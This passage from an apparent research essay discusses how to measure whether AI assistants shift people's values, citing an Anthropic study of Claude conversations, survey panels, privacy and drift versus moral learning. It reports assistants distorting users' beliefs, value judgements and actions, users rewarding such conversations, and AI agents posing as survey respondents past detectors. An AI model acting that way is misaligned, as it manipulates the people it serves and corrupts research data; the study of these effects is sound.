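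AI can also answer surveys for people. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that simple use of an assistant is easy to detect, but that text detectors performed close to chance on agents imitating a whole person. The agents' behaviour still left traces. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling participants clearly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, tracking keystrokes and including open-ended questions that check attention. Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) cites both a warning of a potential existential threat to online surveys and a reply questioning the evidence.

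Even a few respondents letting an AI assistant answer for them could ruin the comparison. Suppose 5 percent of heavy users do this, and the assistant's answers differ from their own by 0.4 standard deviations. Heavy users would appear to have moved by 0.02 standard deviations, the entire first-year change in the example, even if nobody had changed their mind. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. Some interviews should therefore take place in person, including part of the baseline.

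### Reading the conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, provides the most detailed evidence from real use. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then gave the rest separate ratings, from "none" to "severe", for the assistant's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements and actions. For value judgements, "severe" meant that the user systematically handed moral decisions to the AI. Software grouped and summarised similar conversations, so the researchers did not read users' conversations without permission.

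Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for value judgements would mean about 48,000 cases a day. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the scales. In the value cases, users typically asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude judged someone it knew only from the user's account.

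The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass whenever the human's rating was "none", "mild" or "moderate".

A more serious limitation is that the method can identify people who feel pushed into a judgement but not those who have come to agree with it, and the second group matters most for studying slow change. To decide whether harm had occurred, the researchers looked for signs such as regret in the same conversation. They found people who regretted sending messages drafted by Claude, but no cases of actual value distortion in the December sample. They caution that this does not mean there were none. Someone whose values have changed may be content with the new ones.

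The study also measured change over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, the researchers used more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not identify a cause, because the rise took several months and did not appear to be a single step, and the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with this potential above average, but gave below-average ratings where there were signs that a value judgement or action had actually been distorted.

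The study covered one company and could not follow the same person from one conversation to the next. In its work on personal guidance, Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people afterwards. Its privacy terms for interviews allow it to analyse a participant's repeated interviews together and to combine them with aggregated summaries of Claude use. Asking moral questions in those interviews before and after a release would come closer to the panel described above, though all participants would still be users of one product.

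### Access for outsiders and privacy

Companies have a reason to avoid finding that their products change people's values, or to call any change they find an improvement. *Who's in Charge?* is some evidence that companies will still report unwelcome results, since it found that users liked potentially harmful conversations, which is awkward for a company that learns from user feedback. But only the company could decide to run the study, and a company that dislikes a result can choose not to repeat the measurement.

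In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, misuse risks and accuracy, but could not block an unflattering finding. This is progress, though Anthropic chose the partners, held the data and decided what to release. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) shows that METR's sample covered dates before and after a model release, so outsiders can already compare conversations from the two periods. However, each study drew a new random sample, and the programme has not yet supported following the same people over time.

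The appendix also describes how automated labels can mislead. If researchers ask the software for every user's attitude to running, it may label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. A question about users' moral values would risk the same mistake, so it needs an option for conversations that reveal nothing about those values. Most conversations would probably fall into that category.

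Privacy is the strongest objection to linking conversations with survey answers, because the combined record could reveal a person's religion, sexual life or family quarrels. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) conclude in *CLIOPATRA* that such tools' safeguards are insufficient without formal guarantees, which mathematically limit what published results can reveal about one person.

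A panel can avoid much of this risk by collecting less. Participants could agree to share how many hours they used an assistant and how many conversations concerned personal advice, without sharing the text. An independent body could hold the survey answers so that no AI company saw them. Researchers applying to OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* must already explain whether they need to link usage data to outside sources and how they would protect privacy. People who refuse to join may differ from those who agree, but getting consent is worth that possible bias.

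### Drift and moral learning

Value drift is a gradual change in people's values that they did not decide on and may not notice. Moral learning is a change for good reasons. A survey can show that heavy users of a new medium have become more accepting of divorce, but it cannot show whether this is drift or learning. Someone monitoring values in 1995 who treated every fast change as drift would have raised an alarm about growing tolerance of gay people. Trusting the agreement of educated people could also mislead, since in 1600 it might have led an observer to count the doctrine of witchcraft as moral learning.

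*Who's in Charge?* uses authenticity as its test. It argues that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant risks disempowering them when it substitutes its own judgement, however well meant. This test protects people from having a company's values pressed on them. It is less helpful when an assistant persuades someone to give up a belief, held since childhood, that another race is inferior. The change could count as authentic if the person already believed in fairness and had only now applied it consistently. But almost any change can be described as a return to some deeper value, so almost any change could pass the test. People who believe that scripture or tradition should guide moral judgement would also reject the idea that each person must discover their own values.

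Researchers could instead ask whether people accept a change in their values once they know how it happened. After several years, they could show panel members how their answers had changed, tell them how their AI assistant tended to answer the same questions, present the best opposing arguments and ask again. If people abandon a new view after learning how they came to it, the change is better described as drift. If they keep it, the result is less clear, because they are judging the change by the values it gave them. Children who grew up with an assistant would have no answers from before they used one to compare.

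Researchers can also compare users of different assistants. Good reasons should work about equally well whichever assistant presents them, so if users of two assistants moved in opposite directions on the same question, at least one group would probably be following its assistant. Movement in the same direction would be weaker evidence that good reasons had persuaded both groups, because the models may share an outlook.

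No single authority should decide which changes count as drift. Duke George of Saxony, who banned Luther's books in Leipzig, would have called Lutheranism drift, and a modern government could use the label against its critics. Monitors should publish the size and direction of a change, who changed, and whether those people accept it. Citizens, religious groups and political parties can then argue about whether the change is good.

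### When to act before there is proof

If a panel of affordable size began in 2027 and users' values moved away from non-users' by 0.02 standard deviations a year, it would probably detect the change around 2032. By then non-users might be rare, and companies would have trained new models on text that earlier models had helped to write. Some effects might also outlast their cause, as they did in the experiment on X's feed. Proof would come too late when a change is hard to reverse or the comparison group is disappearing.

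Acting on every early sign of changing values would also be a mistake. Fears that the mass media could make people believe anything proved exaggerated, and many of the effects later measured were small. Restricting AI assistants whenever opinions changed would protect whatever values were common at the time, and could take advice away from people who have nobody else to ask.

The easier a measure is to undo, the less evidence it should require. Suppose a new model, tested on a fixed set of moral questions, told users twice as often as the old one whether they were good people. The company could restore the old behaviour within days, so it should not need proof that anyone's values had changed. A law barring everyone under 18 from using assistants would be harder to undo and should require much stronger evidence, such as a change in young people's perceived norms or convictions after a staggered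 release. Monitors should write down these thresholds before they see the results, so that neither a company nor its critics can move them afterwards.

A baseline survey needs no such threshold because it restricts nobody. It also can't be postponed, since researchers in 2030 can't go back and ask non-users what they believed in 2026. The current General Social Survey grant, about $8 million over two years, gives an idea of what a national survey costs.
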